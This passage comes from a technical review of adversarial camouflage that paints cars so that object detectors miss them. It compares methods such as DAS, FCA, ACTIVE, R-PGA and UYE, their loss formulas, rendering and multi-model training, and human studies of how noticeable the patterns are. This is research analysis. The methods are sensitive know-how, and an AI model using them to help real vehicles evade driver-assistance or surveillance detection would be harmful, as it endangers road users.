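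The second route also raises a doubt about what $\mathcal{L}_{BAA}$ achieves. Heat on the road for the label "car" means that the detector is using the road as evidence for "car". A detector that loses the evidence from the car itself may then draw a box in the wrong place or none at all, as Zhang and colleagues hope. But the optimisation also strengthens some of the evidence for the label it is meant to remove. TPA, like DAS, has no separate term that lowers the detector's score. Its other terms smooth the colours and keep them printable.

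The newest method in this line, *Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), combines DAS's connected regions with TPA's use of several layers. It builds a graph of attention across layers, finds the connected regions with a depth-first search, and adjusts the graph's structure so that the pattern's disturbance spreads across the layers. The method is new in that it optimises the connections between hot regions in several layers, whereas $\mathcal{L}_d$ works on one map at a time. The search is not new, because a recursive flood fill like TA2's is already a depth-first search.

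## The view that realistic rendering or many training models matter more

DAS and TPA rely on a weakened or displaced heatmap to cause errors. Some other researchers attack the detector's output directly, and blame weak results on patterns that cover too little of the car or on renderers that draw it unrealistically. Others blame the use of a single source model, and optimise each pattern against several models at once.

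### FCA: full coverage and a direct attack on the output

Wang and colleagues, who designed FCA, criticised DAS for painting only the roof, bonnet and doors, which leaves little of the paint visible from some angles or behind an obstacle. They also considered DAS uncompetitive against detectors, because it targets what models have in common and focuses mainly on classifiers. FCA covers the whole body, and its loss directly lowers the detector's box overlap, object confidence and "car" probability.

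To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the loss, Wang and colleagues also built a version of DAS that covers the whole body. On Faster R-CNN, P@0.5 was 62 for the original DAS, 51 for the full-coverage version and 34 for FCA. Coverage therefore accounts for part of the gap between DAS and FCA, and the loss seems to account for more. But they wrote the full-coverage version themselves, and a poor implementation would also widen the gap between that version and FCA.

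Attacking a model's output risks overfitting to that model, as the DAS paper warned. When Wang and colleagues used only the overlap term, with smoothing, the attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time on YOLOv5, a relative of the source model YOLOv3, but only about 55 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Using all three terms raised the rates on those two models to 72 and 75 per cent, so combining output terms reduces the overfitting but does not remove it.

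### DTA: a renderer that learns from the simulator

The renderer that FCA and DAS use leaves out shadows from the surroundings, reflections on the paint and the transparency of the windscreen. CARLA can draw these effects but doesn't provide gradients. *DTA* gets around this by training a network to imitate the simulator.

1. The simulator photographs a car from one position in 50 random flat colours, then does the same from other positions.
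2. The network receives one of these photographs, with the background removed, and a new colour.
3. It produces a picture of the same car in the new colour.
4. The training software compares this picture with the simulator's photograph of the car in that colour, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

The network converts the original photograph into four sets of numbers for each pixel and combines them with the new texture by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Gradients can pass through this arithmetic. The part that analyses the photograph never receives the new texture, so it doesn't overfit to particular textures.

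Suppose a pixel's value is 0.3 × paint + 0.6, as it might be on a bonnet that reflects a bright sky. Changing the paint from black (0) to white (1) moves the pixel only from 0.6 to 0.9. A renderer without reflections would move it from 0 to 1, so a texture optimised with that renderer would rely on far more contrast than the camera records. Suryanto and colleagues attribute the failure of FCA's texture in their test to this effect. The car's AP@0.5 was 52 in FCA's own renderer but 92 in the full simulator.

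DTA also uses a repeated pattern, which Wang and colleagues had dismissed in FCA as patch optimisation. It computes a 16 by 16 tile and repeats it over the car. The repeated tile looks similar from many angles and can be applied without a map of the car's surface. However, the software projects the tiles as a flat sheet, which is inaccurate on curved bodywork. Random shifts, scalings and rotations during optimisation make the pattern less sensitive to that error.

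A control in the DTA paper suggests caution about how much the optimisation contributes. On EfficientDet-D0, the source model, a random pattern on the car cut AP@0.5 from 0.98 to 0.62 and DTA's pattern cut it to 0.34, so the random pattern produced more than half of the drop that DTA's did.

### ACTIVE: better mapping and a loss over all labels

ACTIVE, the successor to DTA, replaces the flat sheet with triplanar mapping. It uses a depth image to work out where each visible point on the car lies and which way the surface faces there, then projects the pattern from three perpendicular directions. The roof takes its colours mainly from above, a door from the side and a bumper from the front or back, while sloping surfaces blend the projections. The method needs no texture map of a particular car, so Suryanto and colleagues could optimise one pattern over five car models and test it on five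 others.

They also changed the loss. DTA lowers the highest confidence for "car", which leaves a detector free to report the car as some other object. ACTIVE's "stealth loss" considers every label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = -\log\Big(1 - \max_{b,\,c}\; p_c(b)\, o(b)\Big)$$

Here $p_c(b)$ is the confidence that box $b$ holds an object of class $c$, and $o(b)$ is the confidence that it holds any object. The maximum covers all classes and all boxes whose IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5.

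Suppose a painted car gets a box with an object confidence of 0.9, a "car" confidence of 0.05 and a "cake" confidence of 0.8. DTA's loss is −log(1 − 0.05), about 0.05, so the optimiser can barely reduce it further. The stealth loss is −log(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), about 1.27, so the optimiser keeps weakening the box.

Because of the IoU threshold, a confident box with an IoU of 0.49 contributes nothing to the loss, and AP@0.5 doesn't count it as a correct detection. But a driver-assistance system could still brake for that box.

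Suryanto and colleagues' ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time, supports the emphasis on rendering. With DTA's loss and flat projection, the car's AP@0.5 on YOLOv3 was 60. Triplanar mapping lowered it to 48, as did random changes to the size, brightness and contrast of the finished picture. Using both lowered it to 25. Adding the stealth loss lowered it by about two more points when both were used, but made almost no difference when neither was. YOLOv3 was the source model, so these figures show that realism strengthens an attack on that model, but not that it helps the attack transfer to others.

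### Gradient calibration: distance and conflicting views

Even an accurate renderer can update the texture badly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* identifies two ways this happens, and its ablation includes a detector that was not used to compute the pattern.

The first problem is that the renderer samples fewer points on the texture from farther away. Each pixel takes its colour from a point on the texture, and only sampled points receive a gradient. Suppose a door occupies 100 by 100 points of the texture. Close up, it fills 100 by 100 pixels, and every point can receive a gradient. At four times the distance, it fills 25 by 25 pixels, so only 625 of the 10,000 points do. The optimiser then changes scattered points and leaves those between them unchanged. From a slightly different distance, the renderer samples other points.

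The repair, nearest gradient calibration, gives each unsampled point the gradient of the closest sampled point within a set radius. A radius that is too small leaves gaps, while one that is too large spreads gradients to parts of the car where they don't belong.

The other problem is that different views call for different changes to the same paint. Similar views can also produce almost the same gradient many times over and so dominate the total. The repair sorts the views by loss, with the worst failures first, and removes from each gradient $g_i$ whatever lies along the directions of the earlier ones:

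$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp} \rVert^2}\, g_j^{\perp}$$

It then averages the results. For example, if a texture has two colours to adjust, the harder view might have the gradient (2, 0) and the easier one (−1, 1). A plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which loses most of the harder view's gradient. The formula changes the easier view's gradient to (0, 1), so the average becomes (1, 0.5).

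This resolves the conflict in favour of the harder view. To first order, a step based on (1, 0.5) improves the attack on the harder view twice as fast as the plain average would, but slightly worsens the attack on the easier view, which the plain average would have left unchanged. If the attack on the easier view worsens enough, that view moves to the front of the order at a later step and takes priority.

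In the ablation, which used YOLOv3 as the source model, the two repairs together lowered AP@0.5 from 12 to 2 on YOLOv3 and from 41 to 15 on Faster R-CNN. Gradient calibration alone produced most of the drop, lowering the Faster R-CNN score to 18. This is good evidence that transfer can improve a lot without a second source model or a loss term that targets attention.

### R-PGA: a car rebuilt from photographs

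*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator's car with a reconstruction made by 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents an object as a cloud of soft-edged ellipsoids and adjusts their positions, shapes, opacities and colours until renderings match a set of photographs. The renderings are realistic, fast to compute and differentiable.

In the standard form, an ellipsoid's colour can vary with the viewing direction, because the representation mixes the paint with the light falling on it. An optimiser can therefore give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no real paint could do. An earlier version of the method had this fault. R-PGA stores the surface's own colour, roughness, metallic quality and orientation separately, and calculates the lighting from them. The attack changes only the surface colour, so Lou and colleagues can relight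 the car while they optimise the pattern.

They tried to separate paint from light across the whole scene, but this failed because too few photographs showed the scene's edges. They instead used an image-translation model, trained on CARLA data, to relight the background to match the car. For the digital comparisons, they also rebuilt the car from CARLA pictures, so those comparisons don't test the method's main attraction, which is that an attacker could start from photographs of a real car.

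R-PGA also departs from the average over conditions that Athalye and colleagues introduced. A pattern can have a good average and still fail badly from a few angles. Lou and colleagues divide the possible combinations of angle, distance and light into bins and keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for each, a running average of the loss there. They then choose bin $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

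where $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard bins. With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, three bins with scores of 2, 1 and 0 come up about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. All bins start with a score of 10, so that the software tries the whole range early on.

Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling is equivalent to minimising $\tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$, a smooth upper bound on the worst loss, when each score equals the current loss $L_i$. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because the scores are running averages that lag behind the changing texture.

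All three components helped. Averaged over YOLOv3 (the source model) and five other detectors, AP@0.5 was 0.068 with the full method. It rose to 0.097 without the difficulty scores, 0.107 without the relit background and 0.126 without the separation of paint from light. The same pattern had much less effect on two models that Lou and colleagues class as vision foundation models, lowering the score from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP. Either a realistic renderer isn't enough against such models, or one source model is too few.

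### Why several source models should help

Suppose one change to the paint exploits a quirk of model A and lowers its loss by 3, but does nothing to models B and C. Another change exploits a weakness that all three share and lowers each loss by 2. An optimiser that uses only model A picks the first change. An optimiser that minimises the average loss of all three picks the second, because it lowers the average by 2 and the first lowers it by only 1. The researcher doesn't have to know what the shared weakness is or whether it involves attention.

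Averaging doesn't guarantee this result, because a car has room for more than one pattern. The optimiser could put a pattern that fools A on the doors and one that fools B on the roof. Both losses would fall, but both patterns might fail against a fourth model. The case for training on several models is strongest when they differ so much that a separate pattern for each no longer fits on the car.

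Lim, Davis and colleagues (2020) had already trained patterns on groups of detectors and tested them on printed posters and clothing. *DOEPatch* (2023), a patch method, adjusts the balance between the models during training, using min-max optimisation to target the worst case. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that using several models takes a lot of time and computing power, and that different models for the same task can be hard to obtain, so they pursue transfer from a single model. For cars, the supply of models is a minor obstacle, since PADetBench alone covers 48 detectors, but the time and computing power needed are a more serious one.

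Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) applied the idea to a truck in *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization*, building on their earlier framework, *TACO* (2024). They optimised one texture against YOLOv8n, YOLOv5m and YOLOv3 together and tested it on one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors. The AP@0.5 was 0.0972, less than half the score for textures optimised on single models. This gain is large given that the three training models belong to one family and are likely to share quirks as well as real weaknesses.

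### When the models disagree

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the TACO approach with very different source models and found that it transferred less well than HTCA, an attack that uses only one source model. They attribute this to conflicting gradients. If a darker door would lower one model's loss and a lighter door would lower another's, averaging the gradients leaves the door almost unchanged. Camouflage has less room to satisfy both models than a digital attack does, because it must use one texture for every view, while a digital attack can edit each picture separately.

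Agreement between two models is measured by the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The software starts with the least similar pair in a pool of detectors. It then repeatedly adds the model that is least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. The resulting four models are YOLOv3, ConvNeXt and two transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet.

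Liu and colleagues also warn that models can be too different, because the conflicts become severe. Their selection rule has no lower limit on similarity, however, so it leaves the conflicts to a later step, orthogonal gradient alignment. That step divides the texture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, since two models may agree about the roof and disagree about the doors. For each patch $p$, it places the models' gradients side by side in a matrix $G_p$ and replaces that matrix with

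$$G_p' = c_p \, G_p \, \big(G_p^{\top} G_p\big)^{-1/2},$$

where $c_p$ is the square root of the average eigenvalue of $G_p^{\top} G_p$. The new gradients are at right angles to each other and equally long. The software then adds them up, with more weight on the models that the pattern has so far failed to fool.

If two models have gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 1), their plain average is (5, 0.5), so its direction depends almost entirely on the first model. After alignment, the average is about (3.6, 3.6). If two gradients of length 1 point 120 degrees apart, their plain average has a length of 0.5, and alignment raises it to about 0.71 without changing its direction. In the formula as printed, the length of the combined step doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that their method automatically takes shorter steps where models conflict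 strongly.

The clearest test of gradient alignment is their attack on two tasks at once. They optimised a texture against Swin-T, which detects objects, and KNet, which labels every pixel. With a plain sum of the gradients, the car's AP on Swin-T fell from 94 to 57 and its IoU on KNet fell from 84 to 59. With alignment, AP fell to 47 and IoU to 38.

The loss has two main parts. One lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its label. The other lowers and evens out the network's internal responses on the car. This second part resembles an attack on attention, but it doesn't weight the responses by their influence on the "car" prediction, as a heatmap does. The table shows the share of pictures in which the detector's confidence fell below 50 per cent.

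| Version | Source models | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without the output loss | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Without the feature loss | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without smoothing | 63.7% | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Alignment over the whole texture, not in patches | 62.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% |

The output loss matters most, and the feature loss adds 13 to 15 points on the two groups of test models. The full method scores higher on those groups than on its own source models, which is unusual for a transfer test. The source models may be unusually hard to fool because of how they were selected, and the measure doesn't account for how confident each detector was about the plain car.

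The choice of models mattered as well as their number. Training on Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two similar detectors, produced much weaker attacks than training on pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Results improved as the set grew from two models to four, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the first four models already covering its gradients.

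Liu and colleagues also ran their method with one source model and the same physically based renderer, which calculates direct light and reflections. The resulting patterns were strong overall but did poorly against detectors unlike the source model, such as ConvNeXt and RTMDet. Earlier methods improved when moved to this renderer but still fell short of the full method. In these tests, better rendering strengthened the attacks but didn't replace a varied set of source models.

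### Where the predictions differ

Supporters of attention attacks can accept that better rendering strengthens every pattern. They disagree with this view about what happens when patterns are compared using the same renderer, coverage and source model. If attacks transfer mainly because models share attention, a pattern that suppresses the attention heatmap should beat one that lowers the detector's score. If rendering and coverage matter more, that advantage should shrink or disappear, and published methods with more realistic renderers should rank higher.

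On the rendering view, a disturbed heatmap may also be a by-product of any strong pattern. Wang and colleagues found that FCA's paint scattered ResNet-50's heatmap for the car, although FCA's loss doesn't use a heatmap. If any strong pattern has this effect, adding an attention term to a well-rendered attack on the model's output should improve it little. The 13 to 15 points gained from Liu and colleagues' feature loss are evidence against a strict version of that prediction, but their loss acts on all internal responses rather than on the heatmap.

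If the many-models view is right, a new source model should help most when its gradients differ from those already in the set, and a pattern should transfer best to models whose gradients resemble those of its sources. Liu and colleagues found one case that fits the second prediction. Although Swin-T is a transformer, patterns computed on it alone transferred better to convolutional networks than patterns computed on YOLOv3 alone, and Swin-T's gradients were also closer to those of the convolutional networks. The most informative test would use two models with similar heatmaps for a car but opposing gradients. A pattern computed on one should work on the other if the attention view is right, and fail if the many-models view is right.

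## The view that the pattern must also escape human notice

A car covered in garish squares may fool a detector, but people who see it can report it or remove the pattern. Some researchers therefore want camouflage that fools models without drawing human attention. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) is named for this aim, since it is meant to suppress both model and human attention.

Researchers often claim that their attacks are natural or stealthy without testing this. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that made such a claim, 11 of which reported no experiment to support it.

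### Avoiding attention and avoiding suspicion

Psychologists distinguish bottom-up visual attention, which is involuntary, from top-down attention, which follows a purpose. A red car in a row of grey ones catches the eye even if the viewer is thinking about something else, while a driver looking for a free space scans the same row deliberately. Wang and colleagues base the human half of DAS on bottom-up attention. They argue that distortions are salient, so people notice a pattern that looks distorted.

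One response is to make the pattern look like ordinary decoration. In the UYE paper, *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) give the example of *itasha*, cars covered in anime graphics. These cars attract plenty of looks, but people take the graphics for art, whereas they recognise the dizzying patterns that carmakers put on test cars as an attempt to hide something. AdvCam, an early attack of this type, disguises its changes as a natural style. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) reports a study in which 130 people judged AdvCam's pictures "natural and realistic" 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.0 per cent for a conventional adversarial patch.

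The other response is to blend into the background. The survey *Deep Learning in Concealed Dense Prediction* (2025) calls background matching the most common and most studied form of concealment in animals. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022), which introduced a rival method called DAC, argues that decorated patterns such as DAS's may look natural but are still easy for people to see. Because a car moves, however, matching it to its immediate surroundings would require constant repainting, as Fang, Gong and colleagues note in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). They therefore offer a second version that copies something common in the whole scene, such as grass or buildings, much as a grasshopper resembles dry leaves wherever it sits.

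Decoration can succeed even if everyone looks at the car, as long as nobody finds it suspicious. Blending is meant to keep people from looking at the car at all, and only this would count as suppressing bottom-up attention. A pattern can also attract attention and still hide something. Some animals have bright marks that draw a predator's eye away from the outline of the body.

### DAS: a smiling face with protected edges

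DAS uses the decorative strategy. It starts from a seed image, a simple smiling face in the experiments, and paints it on the car to give a starting texture $T_0$. An edge detector then marks the lines of the face in a mask $E$, which is 1 on an edge and 0 elsewhere. As the optimiser changes the texture to $T_{adv}$, it pays a penalty for departing from the seed:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \big\lVert (\beta E + 1) \odot (T_{adv} - T_0) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

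Wang and colleagues set $\beta = 8$, so the weight is 9 on the edges and 1 elsewhere. The weight is squared along with the colour change, so a change on an edge adds 81 times as much to the penalty as the same change elsewhere. Changing a colour value by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty on the cheek and 0.81 on the line of the mouth.

This strongly affects where the optimiser makes its changes. Suppose that changing a colour by $d$ helps the attack by $gd$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda w^2 d^2$, where $w$ is the weight at that point. The best compromise is $d = g/(2\lambda w^2)$. If two points are equally useful to the attack, the one on an edge changes by only 1/81 as much. The colours inside the face shift but its outline remains, as intended, because people rely heavily on shape to recognise things.

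But $\mathcal{L}_e$ does not measure how much a texture attracts human attention. It is zero for an unaltered smiling face, even if that face stands out on a car door, and it penalises changes that make the texture less conspicuous as much as those that make it more conspicuous. How well DAS evades human attention therefore depends on the choice of seed. Wang and colleagues criticised UPC because the bird's head in its pattern attracts attention, but their own edge term preserves a recognisable face.

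Li and colleagues found that changing the seed from a smile to a cat raised people's naturalness ratings of DAS by about 5 per cent. The *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describe a further test with 28 people. Half judged which of two pictures looked more natural on its own, and favoured a flower, a bird and a cat. The other half judged which would look more natural on a car, and favoured a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu.

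The DAS paper also measures how much the appearance term weakens the attack. The first four columns below give each classifier's accuracy in per cent. The last column gives structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. All three versions include the smoothing term.

| Version | Inception-V3 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet | SSIM |
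|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 74.36 | 40.62 | 73.51 | 71.91 | – |
| Attack term only ($\mathcal{L}_d$) | 36.53 | 25.87 | 31.20 | 51.73 | 0.6905 |
| Appearance term only ($\mathcal{L}_e$) | 59.87 | 50.00 | 47.87 | 75.07 | 0.9987 |
| Both | 39.86 | 30.18 | 32.49 | 55.42 | 0.7551 |

Adding the appearance term weakens the attack only slightly, raising average accuracy by about three points. It also raises SSIM by only about 0.06, and the combined pattern remains much closer to the pure attack than to the seed. A larger $\lambda$ pushes SSIM above 0.99, but the attack then loses its extra strength. Without any attack term, the smile cuts accuracy on ResNet-152 from 73.51 to 47.87 per cent, which is over half of the full method's effect.

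SSIM is also a doubtful measure of appearance. The near-perfect score of 0.9987 suggests that the reference picture was of a car that already had the smile on it. If so, the score measures how well the smile was preserved, not how ordinary the car looks. Li and colleagues later compared SSIM with human ratings of camouflaged cars and found a rank correlation of 0.46 in simulated pictures and 0.36 in real photographs. They advise against relying on SSIM when a better measure is available.

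### UYE: a background pattern and a learned naturalness score

UYE combines the strategies. It starts from a pattern that matches the surroundings, then modifies it to attack detectors while a second network scores how natural the result looks. Its forerunner, which *Bridging the Gap* (Xie, 2025) presented a year earlier, also started from a pattern that matched the surroundings.

To make the base pattern, the software renders the car from many positions and compares it with pictures of the scene. It adjusts the texture to reduce the average squared difference,

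$$\mathcal{L}_{base} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{MSE}(X_i, B_j),$$

where $X_i$ is a rendered picture of the car, $B_j$ a picture of the scene and $N$ the number of pairs. Averaging over many views stops the pattern from matching one background and standing out against the rest, but it also makes the pattern a compromise. Suppose a spot on the door covers dark asphalt (brightness 0.2) in half of the views and a pale wall (0.8) in the other half. The best single value is 0.5, which matches neither.

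The second stage needs a map of what the attack should suppress. DAS and TPA take this map from one classifier or detector. Xie and colleagues use DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images, hoping that its features will be less specific to any one detector. Their attention refiner works as follows.

1. DINOv2 turns the picture into a grid of features.
2. A small extra layer, the projector, converts these features into a heatmap. The projector learned to do this from COCO pictures in which masks mark the objects, while DINOv2 itself stayed fixed.
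3. The software repeats this on four overlapping crops of the picture, which preserves more detail.
4. It merges the heatmap of the whole picture with those of the crops in a ratio of 1 to 2.

The projector learned to mark regions that look like any kind of object, whereas Grad-CAM maps the evidence for one label. UYE therefore tries to make the car's surface look like background to DINOv2. Like DAS, it has no term that directly lowers a detector's score.

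Two losses act on the heatmap $A$, using the car's mask $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{iou} = \frac{\sum A \odot M}{\sum (A + M - A \odot M)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{attn} = A_f - \alpha A_b .$$

$A_f$ and $A_b$ are the average heat on the car and on the background, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The first loss treats the heatmap as a predicted outline of the car and measures its overlap with the real one. Its denominator equals the car's area plus the total heat in the background, so both losses fall when the car cools or the background warms, but they weight these changes differently. The table uses the earlier 100-pixel map, in which the car covers 20 pixels.

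| Heatmap | $\mathcal{L}_{iou}$ | $\mathcal{L}_{attn}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 0.9, background at 0.1 | 18/28 = 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Car at 0.45, background at 0.1 | 9/28 = 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Car at 0.9, background at 0.5 | 18/60 = 0.30 | 0.85 |

Adding heat to the background lowers the overlap loss as much as halving the heat on the car, but barely changes the other loss. Neither loss depends on whether the heat on the car is in one block or several, a distinction that was central to DAS.

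Three more terms control appearance. The first, weighted by $\delta$, keeps the texture close to the base pattern. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, raises the learned naturalness score, and the third smooths the colours.

The score comes indirectly from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text. Xie and colleagues prompted it to find the object in a picture, describe it and then rate its naturalness. They also gave it reference pictures, such as a bus in ordinary purple paint (10 points) and a car with a colourful pattern (0 points). The optimiser can't trace gradients through GPT-4o, so the team collected 5,000 of its ratings and trained a ResNet-101 network to reproduce them.

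To check GPT-4o against people, Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate seven patterns rendered under 100 random conditions. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's average scores for the patterns had a correlation of 0.93 with the volunteers' averages. Seven points are very few for such a claim, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.99. Xie and colleagues also used the same seven patterns to pick the best of four prompts. In their main comparison of nine patterns, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's ratings is about 0.76.

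GPT-4o also gave UYE's camouflage 5.86 points and the plain car 5.23. On a toy truck, it gave UYE 6.07 and the bare truck 4.89. Camouflage could hardly look more natural than ordinary paint, so UYE, which the optimiser adjusted to score well with an imitation of GPT-4o, more likely exploits peculiarities in GPT-4o's ratings.

### What people thought of the patterns

Wang and colleagues, who designed DAS, ran two rating studies. In the first, 106 people saw renderings of a car with four patterns and rated their naturalness from 1 to 10. The researchers report results of 60.4% for DAS and between 39.6% and 43.4% for CAMOU, UPC and MeshAdv, another attack on 3D objects. They interpret the 60.4% as the share of people who found DAS natural-looking, but they don't explain how a score out of 10 became a percentage.

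The same participants also had to say what the object was. They chose the correct class 49.6 per cent of the time for DAS, compared with 27.4 per cent for UPC. Wang and colleagues count the higher rate in their favour, because a viewer who can still name the object presumably finds it less strange.

The second study accompanied TA2, which uses the same human-attention loss as DAS. Wang and colleagues paid 165 people to rate nine patterns on the same scale. The averages ran from 2.98 for CAMOU to 4.22 for DAS, all in the lower half of the scale. TA2 scored 3.98, below DAS and only 0.01 above AdvCam. Wang and colleagues blame the drop from DAS on TA2's added attack term and accept that attack strength trades off against naturalness. Neither study included a plain car, so the ratings can't show how far the patterns were from looking normal.

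Two studies by other groups did collect human ratings. Li and colleagues had 126 people rate simulated pictures of a car from 1 to 5. The plain car averaged 3.93, while the highest-rated of the five attacks, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 45 people to test *CNCA*, a new method that generates camouflage with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The plain car scored 4.68 out of 5, and the car with CNCA camouflage scored 2.84.

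| Study | Raters | Scale | Plain car | DAS | Highest-rated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, on DAS | 106 | 1–10, reported as % | not included | 60.4% | DAS |
| Wang and colleagues, on TA2 | 165 | 1–10 | not included | 4.22 | DAS |
| Li and colleagues | 126 | 1–5 | 3.93 | 2.77 at most | MeshAdv, 2.77 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 45 | 1–5 | 4.68 | 2.05 | CNCA, 2.84 |
| Xie and colleagues | 20 | 0–10 | not included | 2.55 | DAC, 6.13 |

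DAS ranked first only in its designers' own studies. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, DAS and FCA scored about the same (2.05 and 2.11), although the only part of FCA that addresses appearance is a smoothing term. Volunteers in the study by Xie and colleagues rated DAS eighth out of nine. Both groups were promoting rival methods, and Xie and colleagues spread every pattern over the car's whole visible surface, while DAS normally covers only part of it. Still, these results give little reason to think that the edge term makes a car look more natural to people.

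UYE did better, scoring 6.02, but came second to DAC, the older background-blending method, which scored 6.13. UYE's average was far above those of DAS, FCA and CAMOU, so the base pattern and the naturalness score probably improved its appearance. UPC scored 5.83 in this study after doing poorly in the first DAS study.

Ratings like these are unstable. The average for LAP, a patch method that starts from cartoon pictures, fell from 5.38 to 3.65 between Xie and colleagues' two rounds, although they describe the set-up as the same. Li and colleagues found that changing the viewing conditions altered naturalness by up to 35 per cent. People rated UPC as more natural than AdvCam overall, but the order reversed at certain angles. Even after Li and colleagues removed inconsistent ratings, the agreement coefficient between raters was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because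 the instructions asked whether each picture was "natural and beautiful", which combines two questions.

### Where people look

A person can stare at a car and still find it natural, so naturalness ratings can't show that a pattern suppresses attention. The most direct test so far is the eye-tracking part of the study by Li and colleagues. It used 2,688 simulated pictures of cars with no pattern, harmless painting or one of five attacks, including DAS. Each participant looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds while a tracker recorded their gaze about 60 times a second. They rated the picture with a key press after the screen went dark, so the rating couldn't affect their gaze.

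People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was concentrated in a small area or fell more on the vehicle. This fits the idea behind DAS that unnatural patterns attract human attention. But distance could explain some of the correlation. A nearby car fills more of the picture, so more of the gaze falls on it, and people also rated nearby cars as less natural.

DAS was designed to evade human attention, but Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze behaviour for it compared with the other attacks (an average p-value of 0.967). A high p-value doesn't prove that people looked at all the patterns in the same way, though DAS ought to have produced some detectable difference if it worked as intended.

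The experiment has weaknesses as a test of bottom-up attention. The participants knew they would have to judge each picture, so they had a reason to inspect the car whatever it looked like. Li and colleagues also discarded 27.58 per cent of the gaze data, partly because some people had looked at too small an area. That rule could have removed the cases in which a pattern held people's gaze most strongly.

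For UYE, Xie and colleagues used DeepGaze, a network that predicts where people will look, instead of eye tracking. They measured the average predicted gaze on the car, with lower values being better.

| Surface | Predicted gaze on the car |
|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.244 |
| UYE's base pattern, before the attack | 0.272 |
| UPC | 0.336 |
| DAC | 0.340 |
| UYE | 0.360 |
| TPA | 0.375 |
| CAMOU | 0.382 |
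| FCA | 0.393 |
| DAS | 0.396 |

Every pattern attracts more predicted gaze than the plain car. DAS, which is supposed to evade human attention, has the highest value. UYE's value is lower but still about 48 per cent above the plain car's. Most of that increase comes from the attack stage, since the base pattern is only 11 per cent above the plain car. On this evidence, UYE reduces the extra attention that an attack pattern attracts but doesn't make the car less noticeable than a plain one.

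UYE does better on a second measure, which uses a network that picks out the most prominent object in a picture. The plain car scored 0.580, UYE 0.571 and DAS 0.682, where lower again means less conspicuous. But both measures come from neural networks, and adversarial patterns can disturb neural networks in ways that don't affect people. Xie and colleagues say it is uncertain whether such tools match human judgements of camouflage.

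Their tests of different settings show most clearly that naturalness and attention are separate. The table lists the weights on closeness to the base pattern ($\delta$) and on the naturalness score ($\lambda$), with AP@0.5 on the YOLOv8 detector as a measure of attack strength.

| $\delta$ | $\lambda$ | AP@0.5 | GPT-4o naturalness | Predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.124 | 3.784 | 0.395 |
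| 0 | 0.2 | 0.380 | 6.449 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.317 | 4.629 | 0.365 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 (final version) | 0.218 | 5.855 | 0.360 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.406 | 5.566 | 0.326 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.439 | 5.573 | 0.284 |

In the first two rows, the naturalness score rises by 70 per cent while the predicted gaze hardly changes. In the last three rows, staying closer to the base pattern lowers the predicted gaze by about a fifth, while the naturalness score falls slightly. Optimising a pattern for naturalness therefore won't necessarily make it attract less attention.

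Testing whether people notice a pattern needs a different task. *IAP* (2025), a paper on patches in digital pictures, showed pairs of pictures to 28 people and asked which one, if either, contained an attack. They identified the pictures altered by IAP 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for an older method. In *SeamCam* (2026), 94 people made 2,390 paired comparisons of how hard camouflaged animals were to find. The paper also offers an automatic measure of this difficulty, but the measure relies on a detection model, so an adversarial pattern might fool it while remaining obvious to a person.

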